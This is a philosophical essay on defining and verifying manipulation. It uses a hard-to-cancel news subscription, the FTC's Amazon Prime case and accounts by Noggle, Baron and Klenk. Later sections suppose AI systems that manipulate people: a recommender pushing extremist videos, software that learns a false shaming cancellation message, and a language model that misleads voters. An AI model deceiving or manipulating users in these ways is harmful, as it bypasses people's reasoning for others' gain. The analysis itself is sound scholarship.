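# Verifying manipulation: the manipulator's intent and gains, and whether external conditions can stand in for them

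## What has to be verified

Most writers distinguish manipulation from two other forms of influence, rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means offering someone reasons and leaving them to weigh those reasons, while coercion means making the consequences of refusing so bad that nobody could reasonably expect them to refuse. Manipulators do not quite do either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including making someone feel guilty for preferring a different course of action, exaggerating the advantages of the course one wants them to take, and nagging.

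Some influences fall between persuasion and coercion, yet hardly anyone would call them manipulative. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression, although the interviewer can learn very little from one good suit about how the candidate behaves from day to day. Philosophers disagree about what separates this kind of influence from manipulation, such as a guilt trip. The question matters because calling an influence manipulative is usually a criticism, and because medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) treats manipulation as a form of power, a way of getting people to do what they were not at first inclined to do, and adds that the line between it and persuasion is often obscure. Anyone who accuses a person or a firm of manipulation has to support the charge, but some of the evidence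 may be in someone's mind or in company files that few people can see.

### The four conditions

Ienca (2023), in *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation*, reviews the literature and outlines an account with four requirements: intentionality, asymmetry of outcome, non-transparency and violation of autonomy. In plainer terms:

- intent: the influencer has an aim in exerting the influence. Accounts differ on what the aim must be. For some it is enough to want the target to act in a certain way; for others the influencer must want to get around the target's judgement.
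- gain: the influencer benefits from the target's response. Ienca's "asymmetry of outcome" is a comparison, in which the result favours the influencer (or a third party) over the target. Gain is the influencer's side of that comparison.
- non-transparency: the target does not know, and could not easily learn, that they are under an influence, or how it works, or why someone is exerting it.
- autonomy violation: the influence impairs the target's ability to decide for their own reasons.

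The internal conditions, intent and gain, are requirements on the manipulator, while the external conditions, non-transparency and autonomy violation, are requirements on the influence or its target. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, Injustice, and Technology*, similarly distinguishes what it takes to manipulate from what it takes to be a victim of manipulation.

The labels "internal" and "external" can mislead. An internal condition need not be a mental state. A firm's extra revenue, for example, is a gain that its accounts record. Some external conditions can't be observed directly, because whether a customer noticed an influence and how they reached a decision are facts about the customer's mind.

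Writers also disagree about which of the four belong in a definition. According to *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023), a study of European consumer law, many regard intentionality and hiddenness as the two necessary elements. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the weaker claim that covertness is a common or salient aspect of manipulation, and may be neither necessary nor sufficient. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly different set: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Ienca's four are best read as a checklist of what someone might have to verify.

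### A subscription that is hard to cancel

In a hypothetical case, a news site sells a monthly subscription that takes one click to start and six screens to cancel. The reader must first confirm the decision, then scroll past a list of what they will lose, decline three months at half price, and fill in a form about their reasons. On the fifth screen, a large button pauses the subscription, and a small grey link leads to the sixth, where the reader can cancel.

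The pause button works as a nudge, a way of presenting options that steers choice without removing any option or changing incentives much. Many people would call the whole arrangement a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users towards choices they would not otherwise make. This type is nicknamed the "roach motel", after a cockroach trap.

Noggle distinguishes psychological manipulation, which works on the target's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes the target's circumstances. The six screens influence readers in both ways. The list of losses is psychological, while the number of screens is situational because it makes leaving take more work whatever the reader thinks or feels.

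The US Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon over Prime membership is similar to the invented one. According to FindLaw, the FTC alleged that customers could enrol with two clicks but had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel.

Four observers of the news site would be able to see different things.

| Observer | Intent | Gain | Non-transparency | Autonomy violation |
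|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Nothing directly; can guess from the design | Can guess from the price and the business model | The wording, order and prominence of every option, but not what readers notice | The extra steps, but not how readers decide |
| Customer | Nothing directly | Their own payments, but not the firm's total | What they themselves noticed | Whether they wanted to leave and gave up, though not always why |
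| Designer | Their own aim and their instructions, but not always the managers' aims | Perhaps sales targets and test results | What the screens display and leave out | Perhaps how many readers drop out at each screen, but not their reasons |
| Court with company files | Memos, minutes and testimony about aims | Accounts, forecasts and test results | User research and complaints | Drop-out figures, complaints and readers' testimony |

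An outsider can verify more than the table may suggest. For *Staying at the Roach Motel* (2023), researchers posed as German, Dutch, English, Texan and Californian consumers, subscribed to up to ten news sites for each persona's country, and then cancelled. The European personas also subscribed to the American sites so that the researchers could see whether a customer's location made a difference. The researchers compared the effort of subscribing with the effort of cancelling, kept the emails that arrived during or after cancellation, and found the roach motel in every jurisdiction, though to varying degrees. Such work can establish exactly how a cancellation route is designed. If a site let Californians cancel in two screens but made Texans go through six, an outsider would know that the firm could build the shorter route, but could only guess why it had not done so for everyone.

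The customer experiences the influence directly but may not be able to report it accurately. A customer who never saw the grey link, for example, cannot report having missed it. Carroll and colleagues also warn that people may misunderstand how an AI system works, and that asking them whether it changed their behaviour can itself push them towards answering yes.

Designers know what they were trying to do, but they may not have considered how their design would achieve it. A designer told to "reduce cancellations" may never have asked whether subscribers would stay because they changed their minds or because they got tired of trying to cancel. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, argues that a hard-to-cancel design can have the function of locking users in even if no individual or group intended that result.

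A court can compel a firm to hand over internal files that other observers can't see. In the Amazon case, the FTC reported that documents found before trial contained comments such as "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world". According to the complaint, as reported by FindLaw, executives rejected a simpler cancellation process because it would affect their "bottom line", which is relevant to gain as well as intent. Such files still need interpretation, because a remark that a practice is shady is good evidence that an employee knew of a problem but weaker evidence of what the employee's superiors wanted. Amazon had argued that its designs and disclosures met or exceeded industry standards and that the processes were clear to most customers (Fortune, 2025). When the case settled, a spokesman said in a statement carried by PBS that the company worked hard to make both joining and cancelling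 clear and simple.

### What makes it manipulation, and how anyone can tell

Someone who asks whether the news site manipulates its readers may be asking one of two questions. The first is about what makes an influence manipulative, and so whether the six screens would count if nobody at the site had meant to keep anyone from leaving. The second is about evidence, and how to find out whether the site had such an aim, assuming that manipulation requires one.

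The definition of manipulation is easy to confuse with the means of recognising it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers both under one heading, the "identification question". A test that the political theorist Robert Goodin published in 1980, which Noggle discusses, shows why they are worth separating. Under this test, interference is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against the target's "putative will", meaning the decision the target would have made without it. Goodin defines manipulation by the same two conditions. They may work as a definition, but they are awkward as a test, because nobody can observe what a particular reader would have done on a simpler page. A firm that shows different pages to different readers can estimate this for a group, but not for any one reader.

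Philosophical method adds to the confusion. Jongepier and Klenk describe conceptual analysis as trying to break a concept into its parts and checking the result against cases where people already use the word. In an imagined case, the philosopher can stipulate what the manipulator wants. A favourite example is Iago, the false friend in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who tells the audience his aims but hides them from Othello. A definition may fit Iago perfectly and still be of little use to someone in Othello's position, who has to infer those aims.

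Carroll and colleagues separate the questions by treating each of their four features first as a possible part of a definition and then as something to measure. The answers can vary independently. Someone may hold that manipulation requires intent and also believe that intent is usually impossible to prove. Someone else may think intent is irrelevant to the definition but still want to read the news site's internal memos, because a memo showing that most readers give up at the fifth screen is evidence about autonomy.

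### Three meanings of "substitute"

When people propose that external conditions could substitute for internal ones, they may have any of three things in mind.

The most ambitious proposal is to redefine manipulation so that it requires neither intent nor gain, which leaves nothing on the manipulator's side to verify. The six screens would be manipulative if they kept readers uninformed and impaired their ability to decide, whatever anyone at the site had wanted. A definition can also remove only one of these requirements. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which concerns AI systems that communicate in human language, offers a definition that does not require intent but does require a benefit to the manipulator.

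A more modest proposal is to use external conditions as evidence of intent, which manipulation may well require. If the way to cancel the subscription is hard to find, and readers who want to cancel keep failing to find it, an observer may infer that somebody wanted them to fail. The inference can be strong or weak, and other evidence can overturn it.

The remaining possibility is to adopt a rule for action. A legislature might require that cancelling take no more steps than joining, and fine any firm that breaks the rule, whatever the firm intended. A testing laboratory might likewise fail any product that leaves a certain share of users unable to do what they came to do. Each body may decide only that proving intent is too expensive or too slow for its purpose, without claiming that intent is irrelevant to manipulation or that the rule reveals it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is similarly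 practical about definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but argues that a legal right against manipulation can use an approximate one.

A legal rule may not need the word "manipulation". In *Enslaving Minds*, Ligthart (2025) examines proposals about which interferences with thought human rights law should forbid. Several of them appeal to manipulation and then explain it in terms of mental autonomy. Ligthart suggests that if autonomy is what matters, it may be more straightforward to base the test on autonomy. Such a test would also cover coercion and the direct alteration of brain chemistry, neither of which is manipulation. It could still require intent, however. Istace, whose framework Ligthart discusses, condemns an intervention when an agent "intentionally undermines" a person's mental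 autonomy.

An objection to one of these proposals may not apply to the others. Suppose a site has six screens by accident, because two old billing systems were merged, and a critic says that calling this manipulation misuses the word. If the critic is right, this is a serious problem for redefinition. Inferring intent from the screens could still be reliable, provided that such accidents are rare, and a legislature could still have reason to make the site shorten its cancellation route.

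If most long cancellation routes turn out to come from neglect, external conditions are weaker evidence of intent. This does not affect the view that manipulation does not require intent, because that view does not depend on inferring intent from external conditions.

Objections to a rule are often of a different kind. Ligthart quotes Sunstein's warning that a legal right not to be manipulated runs a "risk of overbreadth", meaning that it could forbid too much. For instance, a limit on the number of screens in a cancellation process might prevent an insurer from warning a customer that cancelling will leave them without cover. That would be a reason to redraft the rule, but it would not settle what manipulation is or what can be inferred from a long cancellation process about its designers. Similarly, if a rule reduced unwanted subscriptions, that would not prove that manipulation can occur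 without intent.

### Proxies and their errors

A proxy is an observable feature that someone uses as evidence of another feature they cannot observe directly. An outsider who cannot read the news site's memos might use the number of screens as a proxy, and treat any subscription as manipulative if it takes at least four more screens to cancel than to join. Sometimes proxies form a chain. The outsider may infer from the number of screens that the reader's ability to decide is impaired, and then infer from the impairment that the site intended it. Either inference can be wrong.

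A false positive is an innocent influence that the observer classes as manipulative. If manipulation requires intent, the site with the merged billing systems is an example, because it has all six screens but nobody wanted them to hold readers back. A false negative is a manipulative influence that the observer classes as innocent. Suppose a rival site lets readers cancel in two screens, but the second shows a photograph of a young reporter with a line suggesting that she will lose her job if they leave, which the managers know is untrue. An observer who only counts screens would class this site as innocent.

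*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but notes that it can fail with guilt trips, because the target may know what is going on. An observer who looked only for hidden influence might therefore miss a site that openly guilted its readers into staying.

Whether a result is an error also depends on what manipulation is. If manipulation requires an aim to keep readers from leaving, the outsider who condemns the merged billing systems is mistaken, but if the effect on readers is enough, the outsider may be right.

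## Accounts that require something of the manipulator

Most philosophers who write about manipulation would say that the site with the merged billing systems did not manipulate anyone. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes the usual view that a manipulator intends, consciously or not, to get someone to do something, and shows too little concern for that person as an agent. Philosophers who accept some such condition disagree about how demanding it should be. The strictest accounts require the manipulator to intend to put the target into a faulty state of mind. The least demanding accounts don't require anyone to intend anything, as long as the influence exists partly because of the effect it tends to have.

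Gain plays little part in this debate. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, an essay about well-meaning manipulation, discusses the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges other people's happiness. She convinces a widow, for instance, that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back. Amélie is not trying to profit, yet the essay treats her as a manipulator. If that is right, a firm could manipulate its customers at a loss, so financial records showing a loss would not rule out manipulation.

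### Why the aim seems to matter

The best argument for an internal condition compares influences that look the same to the target. Suppose a chemist and a rival are courting the same person, who dislikes the chemist's habit of talking shop over dinner. At dinner the rival mentions a new finding in the chemist's field, knowing that this will set off a long monologue. The finding is relevant to the chemist's work, and the chemist may even be grateful for the news. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) uses a version of this story to show that a target can fail to recognise manipulation. A friend who mentioned the finding out of kindness could use the same words and set off the same monologue, but only the rival would be manipulating the chemist.

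The same holds for whole techniques. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail may be trying to give their suffering the weight it deserves, or may be playing on a listener's pity. A psychologist can use conditioning, which trains behaviour through rewards, to help patients want what they already believe they have reason to want. Noggle retells an old story in which B. F. Skinner's students conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. A list of manipulative techniques that included conditioning would wrongly condemn the psychologist, while a list that left it out would miss the students.

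The manipulator's aim also matters where some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and some defenders of nudges infer that choosing what goes there cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes this with an analogy. Passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a job applicant who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door as it closes.

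Noggle has two further arguments. The first is that manipulation resembles lying, which depends on what the speaker believes. People who sincerely assert something false are mistaken but not lying. The second is that a rule against manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell when they are breaking it. They can usually tell what they are trying to do, but they may not know what would be best for the other person to think or feel.

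The comparisons show persuasively that the reason for an influence affects whether people call it manipulation, but not that the manipulator must have a bad aim, or a conscious one. The chemist's rival and the chemist's friend have different intentions, but they also differ in whether they care about the chemist's evening, so a condition much weaker than a bad or conscious aim could distinguish them.

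### Intending that someone fall short

Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each of which has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those that are relevant to the situation. Desires should conform to what a person believes there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the circumstances and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. On this account, acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's levers away from their ideal settings.

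The definition covers a wide range of behaviour. It is manipulative to stir up someone's anger at a friend who has to cancel a picnic, when only disappointment is appropriate. Tempting someone who has resolved to fast is also manipulative, because the tempter is trying to produce a desire that conflicts with the person's own judgement. Sulking can count even if it conveys no new information. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant. It is Gretel's turn, and she already knows what Hansel would like, but he sulks to make her give his preference more weight than it deserves.

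Noggle considers defining the ideal settings by an objective standard, the target's own or the influencer's, and chooses the influencer's. Reasonable people disagree about which emotions a situation calls for, and he doubts that anyone can supply an objective standard. If the target's standard applied, people would often manipulate others without knowing it. He therefore asks whether the influencer was trying to move the target away from the settings the influencer considered ideal.

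Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, also requires intent but describes the aim differently. For Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, wanting them either to fail to do what they have reason to do or to do it for the wrong reason. The second aim allows the account to cover well-meant manipulation. Suppose a publisher correctly believes that a reader would be better off keeping her subscription, and sets out to keep her by wearing her down. She does what she has reason to do, but because she is tired. Renzo would add that the publisher is still imposing an end on her, even if that end is her own good. The encyclopedia objects that there are several notions of a reason, including moral, prudential, objective and subjective ones, and that the account is hard to evaluate until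 Renzo says which he means.

Evidence for this much intent has to be unusually detailed. Noggle imagines that Smith makes Jones very angry. To know whether Smith acted manipulatively, an observer must find out how much anger Smith thinks is appropriate, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. For the news site, a memo that reads "reduce cancellations" would not establish the equivalent facts about the managers, because they might hope to reduce cancellations by reminding readers of good journalism. A more useful memo would read, "By screen five they have made up their minds to go. One more screen and a third will give up." Its writer believes that readers have decided to leave and wants them to act against that decision.

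Noggle concludes that manipulation is poorly suited to blame and punishment, because strangers can seldom be sure of one another's aims, and friends who can be sure usually have better ways of dealing with the problem. He would rather encourage people to examine their own intentions and feel guilty about bad ones, which may be sensible advice for Hansel but is of little use to a consumer agency.

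### Sincere manipulators

Noggle's choice of standard implies that a racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate his listeners if he sincerely believes the fear is appropriate, since he is moving them towards what he considers ideal. Noggle accepts this awkward consequence, but adds that the racist's sincerity does not excuse him, since sincere racism may be worse than manipulation by someone who only pretends to be racist. When the philosopher Gillian Brock suggested an advertiser who believes in the advertisement as a counterexample, Noggle replied that such an advertiser is not manipulating anyone, just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying.

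Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, makes this answer harder to accept. He describes a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group to frighten her and stop her from thinking clearly. The principal believes that fear and unthinking obedience are ideal for someone like her. Trying to stop someone from thinking is close to a textbook case of manipulation, but on Noggle's account the principal's behavior may not qualify. Werner then imagines Egon, who lies, threatens and plays on people's feelings whenever it helps him. Egon believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests, so he can never intend to lead anyone astray.

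Noggle could reply that such people are rare, and that the right charge against them is selfishness or racism, not manipulation. This defence works better for the racist than for Egon, because Egon treats people as instruments, and Noggle himself describes a manipulator's attitude that way. Noggle could also count only those beliefs about the target's ideal state that come from some attempt to see things from the target's position. Werner thinks it is unclear how much of this Noggle's account already requires. He also argues that Noggle cannot add a plausible requirement of this kind and still treat it as irrelevant whether the influencer's beliefs are justified.

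Philosophers disagree about whether a manipulator must regard the induced state as faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Claudia Mills agrees with Noggle that the manipulator's own view decides what counts as a bad reason, while Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard. Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent. Hanna's standard counts Egon as a manipulator, but it requires an observer to establish what the target really ought to have thought or felt, which is the problem Noggle was trying to avoid.

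At the news site, sincerity would be a strong but limited defence. A publisher who thinks everybody should subscribe to a newspaper does not manipulate anyone by displaying the list of losses if she thinks it is accurate and important. But she presumably does not think readers ought to stay because they failed to notice a link, so if she is relying on them to miss the grey link, her good opinion of newspapers does not help her. Only a publisher with no standards at all for how readers reach a decision would be innocent of manipulation in both cases. To find manipulation on Noggle's account, a court would need evidence of the publisher's view of the reader's state of mind as well as her view of the product.

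### An aim and a disregard for the means

Marcia Baron requires less of the manipulator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do what the manipulator wants, "together with recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". A fundraiser who needs a signature by Friday might flatter a donor, hurry her and hint that other donors have already agreed. He would be just as happy if she signed for excellent reasons, but he disregards the risk of clouding her judgement.

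This fits many ordinary manipulators better than Noggle's definition does, since few people set out to produce faulty emotions. But the account has to specify what the manipulator is reckless about. In an earlier paper, Baron described manipulativeness as a vice of going too far in influencing others. The encyclopedia points out that people can also go too far in other ways, such as by coercing someone or by continuing to offer rational arguments to someone who has made clear they want no more. We wouldn't call the persistent arguer a manipulator. The relevant recklessness is probably disregard for whether the target can still judge the matter properly.

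How Baron's view applies to sincere manipulators depends on what recklessness means. In criminal law it usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Egon may not be reckless in this sense, because he sees nothing wrong with the states he produces in other people and so may not recognise any risk. If recklessness also covers risks that he ought to have recognised, he is reckless, but an observer then has to defend a standard for which risks those are.

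For the news site, an investigator would only need to show that managers wanted to keep subscribers, knew that the design was stopping people who had decided to leave, and kept it without a good reason. Test results, complaints and warnings from staff could all show this, without a memo in which someone hopes that readers will give up. The FTC's allegation that Amazon executives rejected a simpler cancellation process is evidence of this type, provided that the executives also knew what the existing process did to customers.

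But people can avoid acquiring the knowledge. A publisher who never commissions user research has no test results to ignore. A court might treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it would then have to establish that the ignorance was deliberate, which again means investigating the publisher's state of mind.

### Aims that the manipulator is not aware of

Manipulators may not know what they are doing. In an example from Kate Manne, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan has no conscious intention of doing so. Baron likewise holds that manipulators may be unaware of their aims, and Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

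A defender of a stricter condition can deny that Joan is manipulative. Her relatives feel guilty, but she has not tried to make them feel that way, though she may be self-absorbed or dishonest with herself. Noggle similarly thinks that children who sulk because they sincerely think they deserve more attention may be selfish but do not act manipulatively.

This reply is consistent but has a drawback. People readily call some young children manipulative, and psychiatrists use the word of some patients for whom the behaviour is a habit. An account that required complicated conscious intentions would imply that they were nearly always wrong. But one of Noggle's reasons for caring about intent is that people can tell whether they are breaking the rule. Anyone who counts Joan as a manipulator has to give up that reason, because Joan could examine her conscience thoroughly and find only generosity.

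Part of the disagreement may be about the word "intention". *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* requires manipulative behaviour to be intentional, but says that intentional behaviour need not be entirely deliberate or transparent to the person doing it. On this understanding, Joan does intend her relatives to feel guilty but hasn't noticed that she intends it.

Joan's testimony cannot settle whether she has an aim of this sort, so an observer has to look for it in a pattern of behaviour. The observer might ask whether her presents get larger when relatives stop visiting and smaller when they return, whether she mentions what the presents cost, and whether a warm letter of thanks satisfies her or only a visit will do. Each answer would still have an innocent explanation. For example, a lonely person may give the most to the relatives she misses most.

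A designer at the news site could be in Joan's position. She might sincerely believe that the extra screens protect readers from cancelling by accident. But if she cares about accidents, we would expect her to have added a confirmation screen before the one-click purchase too. If she has added confirmations only where a mistake would cost the firm money, this suggests an aim she has not admitted to herself. Another team might design the purchase page, however, so a single inconsistency like this is worth checking for but proves little on its own.

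### Indifference to the target's reasons

Michael Klenk thinks that philosophers have been looking for the wrong thing, because what makes people manipulators is that they don't aim to reveal reasons. A persuader wants to change someone's mind by revealing reasons to them, while a manipulator chooses whatever method works, whether or not it does this. Klenk uses "revealing reasons" to mean helping someone to act on reasons because they recognise them, and he allows that an emotional appeal can do so.

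Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* supports this with cases that Noggle's account seems to misclassify. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat his food or he will hurt himself. He does not obviously want her to have a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, since such a threat would alarm anyone. A cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where children will take it wants them to eat salad and does not care about producing faulty states of mind. A politician who does not care about the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it because she has found that good arguments win elections.

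These cases vary in strength. Noggle could treat Mark like Hansel, as someone who wants his own feelings to weigh more with Carola than they should. The politician is harder for Noggle because she improves her voters' beliefs, but it is less obvious that she manipulates them. Someone might call her a hypocrite and still think the voters have no complaint about how she persuaded them.

Klenk first stated the condition as a pair of conditionals:

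- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- If the influencer had chosen a given method, it would have revealed reasons to the target.

An influencer who violates either conditional acts manipulatively. The politician, who would have switched to slogans if they had worked better, violates the first. The second is meant for situations in which every available method reveals reasons. Klenk imagines influencing Mr Spock, the logical character in *Star Trek*, through written proofs alone, and thinks this could still be manipulation if the proofs serve a nefarious end. But the second conditional does not seem to classify it as manipulation, because any proof would reveal reasons to Spock. A doctor who sincerely tries to explain a treatment, but picks a chart that confuses the patient, also seems to be wrongly classified as manipulative,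 because the chart reveals nothing to the patient.

Klenk's later version avoids both problems by focusing on why the influencer chose the method. He now defines manipulation as influence that aims at some goal through a method not chosen to reveal reasons. The doctor chose the chart to explain, so she is not manipulating anyone. Someone who sends Spock proofs because nothing else works on him is manipulating him. Klenk also changed the name from "carelessness" to "indifference", because manipulators may plan very carefully.

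The condition describes the news site well. Its managers wanted to keep subscribers and compared designs only by how many people stayed, so they were indifferent to whether readers stayed for a reason. An investigator could check what the firm measured and whether anyone ever rejected a design because it confused readers. The investigator would not need to establish whether anyone had hoped readers would be confused.

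The indifference view may also classify too many other firms as manipulators. Suppose a rival site explains its prices and cancellation terms clearly, but only because clear pages sell more subscriptions. It would have used confusing pages if those had sold better. On the indifference view, the site manipulates its customers even though they know exactly what they are buying. Klenk can accept this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. He says lovers may manipulate each other legitimately and parents often manipulate small children. But if honest shops and affectionate couples count as manipulators, calling someone a manipulator is no longer much of a criticism. Klenk himself says that avoiding too broad a classification of generative AI systems remains "a key challenge".

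### Influence that exists because of its effect

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson do not require the manipulator to have any particular state of mind. On the Cardiff University blog, they start with an imaginary engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to recommend videos and advertisements that will interest people. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. It ends up showing extremist videos together with advertisements for guns, because both sympathetic and horrified viewers keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this. The four philosophers think that the algorithm manipulates at least the horrified viewers, although it has no intentions and its designer had no bad ones.

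They propose two requirements. The behaviour must tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and this tendency must help explain why the behaviour exists. The Instagram algorithm meets both. It shows the videos partly because people who see them then watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

Klenk also explains hard-to-cancel designs by their function, but the two views differ on the site whose clear pages sell well. On the function account, those pages are not manipulative, however indifferent the managers may be, because they do not bypass anyone's reasoning.

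The proposal is partly a recommendation about how to use the word "manipulation". In the abstract of their chapter, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues compare three options: adjusting existing theories slightly, no longer worrying about whether machines literally manipulate, and changing the concept so that it makes better sense of machines. They tentatively favour changing the concept. The objection that ordinary speakers reserve the word for people with intentions therefore does not refute them, although a critic may fairly ask whether the revised concept should still be called "manipulation".

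On this account, whether the news site's cancellation screens are manipulative depends on the history of their design. Suppose the firm tries twenty cancellation pages on different groups of readers and automatically keeps the one that loses the fewest readers. The six screens win because tired readers give up, though nobody looks into why they won. They are manipulative on this account, because readers' giving up explains why the design survived. If the screens instead resulted from merging two billing systems, they are not manipulative, at least at first. But suppose an engineer later offers to remove four of them, and the managers decline after seeing how much revenue the firm would lose. The screens have not changed, but their effect on readers now helps explain why they are still there. An investigator who asked only about the design's origin would miss this.

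### Daniel and the random message

The blog post uses an example to explain why an account of manipulation should keep some condition about the source of the influence, even one as thin as this. Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship in which he and his partner drank heavily. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner and feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has influenced him in a way that bypasses his reasoning, and the desire conflicts with what he thinks he should do. If manipulation were nothing more than influence of this kind, the stranger would have manipulated him, which is absurd.

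Restricting manipulation to actions would not help much. If the stranger orders the wine that Daniel's partner used to drink, that action may affect him just as strongly, but the stranger is not manipulating him. If instead a bar owner who knows Daniel's history has hired a lookalike to sit where he will see her, the owner has manipulated him, even though his experience could be the same in every detail. Whatever makes the difference must lie outside Daniel and what he sees.

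All of the conditions in this section can account for the case of Daniel and the stranger. The stranger has no aim regarding Daniel, conscious or otherwise, so there is nothing for her to be reckless about. She is indifferent to whether her face reveals reasons to him, but Klenk also requires that the influence have a purpose, and her looks have no purpose regarding Daniel. Their effect on him also doesn't explain why she looks as she does. The case is therefore strong evidence against defining manipulation by its effects alone, but it cannot show which of these conditions is right.

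The result is less certain for software that learns by trial and error and sometimes tries something at random to see what happens. Suppose the news site uses such software to assemble its cancellation messages from a large stock of phrases. It happens to produce the false sentence "Everyone else on your street has stayed", and a reader who was about to leave feels ashamed and keeps her subscription. The software records the success and begins to show the sentence to other people.

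| Condition | The stranger at dinner | The random message, first time | The message once the system repeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent that the target fall short | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, unless a designer planned for such messages | The same |
| Recklessness | Not manipulation | Possibly, by designers who set no limits on what it could say | More likely, if they saw the results |
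| Unconscious aim | Not manipulation | Only if a designer has one | The same |
| Indifference | Not manipulation | Probably manipulation | Manipulation |
| Function | Not manipulation | Probably not manipulation | Manipulation |
| None | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |

The function account treats the message differently on the two occasions because a random draw explains its first appearance, while its power to shame people explains why it keeps appearing later. The two readers see the same false sentence, and neither could tell from the screen which case she was in.

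The first verdict can be challenged, though. The draw was random, but the firm allows random draws because some of them will work. Someone could say that the message appeared as part of a search for effective messages, and that its effect was the kind the search was meant to find. The message therefore probably counts as manipulative straight away on the indifference view, because the system as a whole serves to keep subscribers and nothing in it favours messages that reveal reasons. The source of the phrases also matters. If a copywriter supplied the line about the street because it would embarrass people, its effect explained its presence before the system chose it.

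This makes the random message weaker evidence than the case of Daniel. Almost everyone will agree about the stranger, but people have few settled ways of talking about machines that try things once. Someone who thinks the first reader was manipulated is not obviously misusing the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that such a reaction can be explained without giving up the internal condition, by tracing the manipulation to designers who did not take enough care to prevent it.

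### Whether the weaker conditions are easier to verify

Klenk presents it as an advantage of his view that manipulation is easy to assess. Because the view depends on what an influencer would have chosen in other circumstances, he hopes researchers can study manipulation with causal models instead of guessing at intentions. Roughly, they would ask whether an influencer chose a method that does not reveal reasons when they could have used one that does.

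This could work well for some software. An engineer can copy a recommendation system, reward the copy for how well people understand their options, and compare what the two versions display. But nobody can copy Mark, so an observer must still make inferences about his character and motives to judge what he would have said to Carola if an honest conversation about his cooking had been just as likely to succeed. The observer must also decide which methods reveal reasons, and Klenk acknowledges that putting this into practice needs further work.

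Indifference is hard to verify because it is the absence of a concern. One memo can show that a manager wanted to wear readers down, but to show that nobody cared whether readers understood the page, an investigator has to search everywhere that concern might have appeared. If the files don't mention it, the managers may never have thought about readers' reasons, or they may have discussed them without writing anything down.

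The function account replaces questions about minds with questions about history, and a firm that tests its designs often has a record of that history. The record may list each version, how many readers saw it and the measure used to pick the winner. Even so, it may not show whether managers kept the merged billing screens because of the revenue or because they had no money for a redesign. An investigator could check whether the firm found money that year to fix faults that were driving subscribers away. It is also unclear how much of a design's survival the effect must explain. And the investigator still has to establish that the screens bypass readers' reasoning, an external condition with its own difficulties.

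A weaker condition therefore helps most with firms and software that leave records or that engineers can test again, and least between friends and relatives, who don't record their attempts to guilt-trip each other. Noggle observes that friends and relatives are the most likely to know one another's motives, so Gretel may find it easier to judge what Hansel intends than to reconstruct how he developed the habit of sulking. Someone who has seen only the six screens has neither Gretel's knowledge of the person nor the investigator's access to the files, and on any of these accounts would need to find out why the screens are there.

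## Accounts that look only at the influence and its target

Someone who has seen only the six screens might ask what they do to readers instead of why they are there. Several philosophers and AI researchers define manipulation so that the answer would be enough, or nearly enough, to decide whether the screens manipulate readers. Their definitions leave out the influencer's state of mind, and most also leave out gain. The best-known definition of this kind treats manipulation as hidden influence, but others allow that people can be manipulated and know it.

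### The same effect from a different source

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Othello hears the same lies and forms the same false belief about Desdemona. His belief seems flawed in the same way whether or not Iago has a mind.

A further argument concerns influences with no identifiable author. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, describes a political campaign that uses a language model to write individual messages to voters. Some of the messages may mislead people without anyone on the campaign staff knowing or wanting it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) suggests that such unintended manipulation may be a greater threat than deliberate manipulation with AI. If manipulation required an intention to mislead, a campaign could avoid the charge by letting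 software write its messages and never reading them. A recklessness condition would cover careless staff but not staff who had taken every reasonable precaution, even though the voters would be just as misled.

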